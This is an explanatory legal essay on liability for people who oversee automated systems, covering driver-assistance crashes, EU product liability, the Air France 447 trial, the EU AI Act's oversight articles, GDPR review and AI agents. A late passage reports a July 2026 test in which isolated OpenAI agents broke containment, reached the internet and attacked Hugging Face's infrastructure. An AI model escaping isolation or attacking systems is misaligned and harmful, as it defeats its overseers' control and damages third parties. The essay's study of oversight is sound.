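The update did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA soon opened a second investigation into whether the remedy was adequate, and noted 20 crashes involving cars that had received the update. Those crashes do not prove the update failed, since even a good remedy would not prevent every crash. It would be better to compare crashes per mile before and after the update, among drivers using Autopilot on similar roads.

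### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, among other factors.

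According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as losing concentration while using machinery, and a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. If Marta's car had been sold under these rules, the manufacturer could not rely only on the sentence in its manual about stationary vehicles. A court might treat her eight seconds on a music menu either as an ordinary loss of concentration or as misuse that no manufacturer should have to allow for.

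The directive also divides damages differently from Florida law. A third party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. If Paul's family lost €3 million and a court found Marta two-thirds to blame, the family could still claim the full €3 million from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from Marta under national law. In Florida, the family could collect only €1 million from the manufacturer and would have to pursue Marta for the rest. But if Marta herself had been injured, a European court could reduce or refuse her compensation because of her own fault.

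The injured person must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence would not help much with automation complacency, because psychologists demonstrated it experimentally in 1993.

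Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale while they still control the product, for example through software updates. A company that learns from its cars' data that drivers are ignoring the warnings will find it harder to argue that its responsibility ended when the cars left the factory.

### What an employer should expect

An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong. It can also be negligent itself, for example by understaffing a control room, or by leaving one person alone in a test car, as Uber did. If nobody could have kept up with 20 taxis, Jan was not negligent, so the company is not liable on that basis. But the same fact is strong evidence that the company was negligent in assigning him that many.

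Employers also decide what training supervisors receive. A supervisor who almost never has to act gets little practice on the job, so the employer has to provide it. Someone who sues over poor training still has to explain what was missing and how it would have helped, which Moore failed to do in *Benavides*. Even when the shortcomings are specific, proving that they caused the accident can be difficult, as the French criminal proceedings over Air France Flight 447 showed.

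Air France and Airbus, which built the aircraft, stood trial in Paris in 2022 for involuntary manslaughter. Investigating judges had dropped the case in 2019, but an appeal court reinstated it. The prosecution accused Air France of failing to train and inform its pilots adequately about what to do if the airspeed sensors iced over, and Airbus of underestimating the danger. Both companies denied criminal fault. The maximum fine was only €225,000 each, so the families mainly wanted a public finding of guilt.

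In April 2023 the court acquitted both companies. It found that Airbus had been negligent in several ways, including its handling of a type of sensor known to ice over more often, and that Air France had been careless in how it informed its pilots about sensor failures. But a criminal conviction required the causal link between these faults and the crash to be certain, and the court considered it only probable. It still held the companies civilly liable, because French civil law can compensate people for a lost chance of avoiding harm, which does not require the same certainty.

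The pilots' reactions came between the companies' faults and the crash, which makes it hard to prove that the faults caused it. Better information might have led the pilots to keep the nose level when the autopilot disconnected, but no one can be certain. Jurors in *Benavides* faced a similar uncertainty about McGee, but they only had to decide what was more likely than not. A criminal court that demands certainty will often acquit an employer whose poor training made a mistake much more likely, because a well-trained person might have made it too.

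The prosecution had not asked for convictions at the first trial, but it appealed against the acquittals. At a second trial in autumn 2025, it asked the appeal court to convict both companies. The court set its judgment for 21 May 2026.

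## Human oversight of automated decisions and AI agents

Employers also assign people to check software's decisions about loans, job applications and payments. Suppose Marta works at a bank, where she confirms or changes an AI system's recommendations on loan applications. The system recommends rejecting Lena's application for a loan to buy a flat because it has counted a debt she repaid as unpaid. The receipt is in Lena's file, but Marta confirms the rejection without opening the file, and Lena loses the flat.

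The three questions from the road cases apply here too. If Marta's colleagues had already found several repaid debts that the system counted as unpaid, she should have known about this weakness. It is harder to settle what she should have noticed, because anyone looking at the road would have seen the van, but only someone who opened Lena's file would have seen the receipt. A court therefore has to decide how much of each file a careful reviewer reads. To correct the mistake, Marta needed a few minutes and the authority to overrule the system, rather than quick reflexes. If the bank would have rejected Lena anyway because her income was too low, Marta's carelessness made no difference.

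Lena would probably pursue the bank instead of Marta. Lena's loss is financial, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. European law also puts most of the duties on the organisations around the reviewer.

### Article 14, item by item

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops or markets such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The official text (European Commission, *Article 14*) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

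| Item | The overseer must be able to | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it sometimes misses repayments |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a rejection just because the system recommended it |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 62 means a 62% chance of repayment or something else |
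| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She can approve Lena's loan |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it if it starts rejecting everyone from one town |

The first three items concern what Marta knows and notices, and the last two concern what she can do. None of them imposes a duty on Marta. The provider must enable her to override the system, but Article 14 does not specify when she must do so. A court could still use the provider's instructions as evidence of what a careful reviewer would have known, much as it could use a car owner's manual.

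Interpreting an output can be difficult even when the numbers are clear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a recruitment system whose provider regards a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. She also can't rely on the provider's threshold alone, because European courts have tended to judge discrimination more by context than by statistics.

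Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that Article 14 does not specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. He gives the example of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Any of them was allowed to press it, but no one had been given that responsibility. If a bank gives 30 reviewers a stop button without telling any of them when to use it, they may also fail to press it when needed.

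For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

### Awareness of automation bias

To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt that making reviewers aware of it is the right remedy. In the research they review, its causes include tiredness, training, the presentation of information on screen, task complexity and workload. Knowing about the bias does not give a reviewer more time per file. In Mackworth's experiments, urging people to be attentive did not help.

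The Act also assigns the duty awkwardly. Only the provider's article mentions automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation using the system, decides how many files Marta gets and how long her shift lasts. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because oversight must be effective, deployers must address the causes they control, and providers must do more than tell reviewers that the bias exists. Their reading is plausible but does not have the authority of a court ruling.

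Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision would be difficult. Marta might have rejected Lena for a bad reason of her own, and no one could tell from one decision whether she did that or deferred to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine working conditions and records, including the time stamps on decisions. If Marta confirmed 60 rejections in ten minutes, an expert could find evidence of automation bias without knowing what she was thinking in each case.

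The Act's focus on one bias could also lead providers to design systems that make reviewers too suspicious. Marta might then overrule good recommendations, which costs the bank money and can harm applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier think the legislators may have accepted this risk because they preferred human mistakes to decisions effectively made by a machine.

### What the deployer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties that the Act places on deployers such as Marta's bank. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the role. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the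 automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law.

Authority is probably the easiest of these to fake. The privacy association IAPP reports that companies asked about oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter test, which the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed for autonomous weapons. Under this test, it must be possible to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who is formally responsible but can neither understand nor change the system fails. Marta would also fail if overruling the system required three signatures and her bonus depended on how many files she closed.

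These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

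Official guidance is also incomplete. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk. Another firm, Freshfields, notes that human involvement can still support an argument that a system does only preparatory work, which may exempt it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this exemption because providers assess for themselves whether it applies, even though a system meant only to support Marta's decision may in practice determine it through automation bias. An exempt system is not subject to Article 14.

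The EU also has no special rules on how injured people can prove fault when AI is involved. The Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive in February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Marta's personal liability therefore depends mainly on national law.

### Whether human review works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do the checking that the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt, and allow agencies and vendors to avoid accountability when the algorithms do harm.

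In one of Green's own experiments, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes, he and Yiling Chen gave participants the files of people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in them. In a medical study that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance were attributable to automation bias. The AI may still have prevented more errors than it caused, but the study shows that trained reviewers often fail to catch its mistakes.

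Green wants to replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification.

Defenders of oversight accept much of the criticism. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and find it ironic that organisations often buy these systems because they expect them to outperform human experts, then appoint the same experts to supervise them. But they think the right response is to work out when oversight is effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues build on their work in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). An overseer must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to act.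 Without that control, they warn, oversight makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that checking outputs one at a time is only part of oversight. A second person should review the results of many decisions over days or weeks, and a third should check that the organisation is following the rules. If the system counts 5% of repaid debts as unpaid, Marta might see a few odd files a month and dismiss them, but an analyst comparing a thousand rejections with the repayment records would find the pattern in an afternoon.

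The two sides differ mainly on the burden of proof. Green would not let an agency rely on human review until it has evidence that the review works, while his critics would allow oversight and try to improve it. For a court judging a bank after harm has occurred, Green's position seems the better starting point. The bank chose the arrangement and can easily test it by adding files with known mistakes to Marta's queue and counting how many she catches. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The test files would also make errors less rare, which helps people stay alert.

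### Meaningful human involvement

Lena can challenge the bank before December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the applicant obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

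Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click a button. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are influential but do not bind courts.

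The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how the agency had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

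Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Marta could have good training, full authority and an awareness of automation bias, and the score might still determine the outcome. The *SCHUFA* judgment supports this conclusion, but the court did not decide the point because the AI Act did not exist yet. The court also did not specify how thoroughly a reviewer must look at a file. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are planning joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

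Routine approval fails the guidelines' test because the reviewer would approve the recommendation whatever the file contained. A high approval rate does not prove that approval is routine, because if the system is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of its recommendations. Better evidence is whether Marta opened the files, how long she spent on them and which recommendations she changed.

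The same evidence would also affect Marta's position. If the bank tells a data protection authority that she made every decision herself, it has to explain how she did so in ten seconds per file. If it admits she could not have, it can hardly blame her for missing Lena's receipt.

### Setting a goal but not the steps

Marta sees a complete recommendation before anything happens, whereas a person who uses an AI agent sets a goal, and the agent chooses the steps and carries them out. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act covers agents as AI systems, though not as a separate category. It calls the Commission's views on agents "only preliminary".

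Whether Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act will apply to an agent depends on its purpose. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but usually not one that writes code or tidies up files. People who use an agent privately are also not deployers under the Act. But they are often its only overseers, as *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) observes, while most research on oversight has studied experts. For most uses of agents, then, the user's liability depends on ordinary negligence and contract law.

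Suppose Jan works for a company that stores pictures for professional photographers, and he tells an agent to cut storage costs by a fifth. He can't predict exactly what it will do, but the rule only requires him to foresee the kind of harm it might cause. Deleting files is the obvious way to save space, so he should foresee that the agent might delete some that customers need.

Other outcomes are less obvious. The agent might email customers in Jan's name and ask them to close their accounts. Whether he should have foreseen that depends largely on whether he gave it access to his email. Even a user who cannot foresee an agent's plan can list what it can access. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers make a similar inventory, which they regard as the provider's basic task. It covers the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.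 This is reasonable to expect of a company that sets up an agent, but probably too much to expect of someone using one to book a holiday.

An AI agent might break the law while pursuing a lawful goal. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that hire people through online job platforms to do physical tasks. The people hired may not know they are taking part in a crime, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind. If the user asked for something legal and could not predict what the agent would do, there may be nobody to convict. Krook proposes a new law that would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent or carelessness. Such a law would need a way to decide when a risk has become common knowledge. The risk of AI inventing legal citations became common knowledge among lawyers only after about two years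 of publicity and official warnings.

An incident in July 2026 shows how quickly expectations may have to change. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. Perez describes how about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer running a similar test today could hardly call such a break-in unforeseeable. Jan has a better argument that a break-in was unforeseeable in his case, because he was using an ordinary office agent with its safeguards on, and nobody had asked it to hack anything.

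### Approving, limiting and checking

Jan's company can supervise the agent in three main ways, and the choice affects who is likely to be at fault.

| Method | What a court would look at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | What the request displayed and how long the approver took | Approval becomes routine as requests multiply |
| Set limits beforehand | Whether the limits covered the foreseeable kinds of harm | The agent can still do harm within the limits |
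| Check afterwards | How soon a careful person would have checked | Some damage is permanent by then |

Approving each action looks the safest, because the agent does nothing without permission. The legal drawback for the approver is that, having allowed the action, they make the agent's mistake their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. In an article that the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025) summarises, Green likewise points to overseers with tight schedules and many cases.

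When a company limits what an agent can do, it makes the important decision earlier and without time pressure. Jan's company could let the agent move files to a holding area but not delete them permanently. It should enforce this through the agent's account permissions, since an agent may misinterpret or fail to follow a written instruction. If the company sets no such limit and the agent deletes a wedding album, the company cannot describe the failure as a momentary lapse of attention, because it had weeks to consider the limit.

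Checking afterwards works for mistakes that people can undo. If deleted files stay in the holding area for 30 days, a weekly check gives the company about four chances to find an error. The same check comes too late to prevent the harm from a payment to a fraudster or an email that customers have already read.

Checking also assumes that somebody can stop the agent after finding a problem. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm caused by AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. This probably exaggerates how often stopping fails, because a system stopped in time is less likely to cause harm and appear in such a collection. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, people usually lacked the technical means to stop agents, and the legal authority to stop systems causing financial and social harms. An agent may have started tasks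 on several other services, and closing its window on Jan's screen does not end them.

A user who switches off an agent's approval requests may be taking more effective care than somebody who approves everything without reading it, provided he has confined the agent to actions he can reverse and checks its work regularly. He is in a much weaker position if he gave the agent full access and switched off the requests because they annoyed him.

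### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the company chooses approval. The agent sends Jan 200 requests a day, and he spends ten seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. One day he approves the permanent deletion of a folder containing the only copies of a photographer's wedding pictures, and the photographer sues.

Opening the folder and checking for another copy would have taken two minutes, but doing that for every request would take six hours and 40 minutes, almost his entire working day. If one request in 2,000 is dangerous, he sees a dangerous one about every ten working days.

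A court would have to apply general negligence rules to what Jan knew. According to the log, the request appeared on his screen and he clicked "approve". But he may have clicked without reading or understanding it, as doctors do with drug alerts they have learned to ignore, so the click alone should not be enough to prove knowledge under a rule that requires actual knowledge.

Constructive knowledge depends on what the request contained. If it read "Permanently delete 4,112 pictures. No other copy exists", anyone could have understood it in ten seconds, and a court could treat Jan as knowing it. If it showed only a folder name and a line of code, he would have had to investigate, and the court would ask whether a careful approver would have done so. A careful approver probably would have investigated a permanent deletion. It is harder to say that Jan should have investigated all 200 requests,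 because the company had not given him time to.

Besides what was on the screen, Jan knew that he had stopped reading. A court could find him at fault for continuing to approve requests he knew he wasn't checking, much as it could fault a driver who keeps driving when he knows he is tired. The decisions about invented citations support the same conclusion, but those lawyers had only a few citations to look up in each filing. Jan had 200 requests a day, a number somebody else had set.

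The photographer's lawyers would therefore ask what the company knew. Its logs recorded the number of requests, the ten seconds Jan spent on each and how rarely he refused one. Anyone who read them could have seen that he was not really reviewing the agent's work. If he had told his manager that he couldn't keep up, the company would have had actual knowledge of the problem.

The company also had an alternative that would have taken less of Jan's time. Suppose only ten of the 200 daily requests are for permanent deletions and the other 190 are for reversible changes. The company could let the agent make the reversible changes without asking, check a sample of them each week, and have Jan spend two minutes on each deletion. He would then have opened the folder with the wedding pictures. These reviews would take him 20 minutes a day, 13 fewer than he was already spending.
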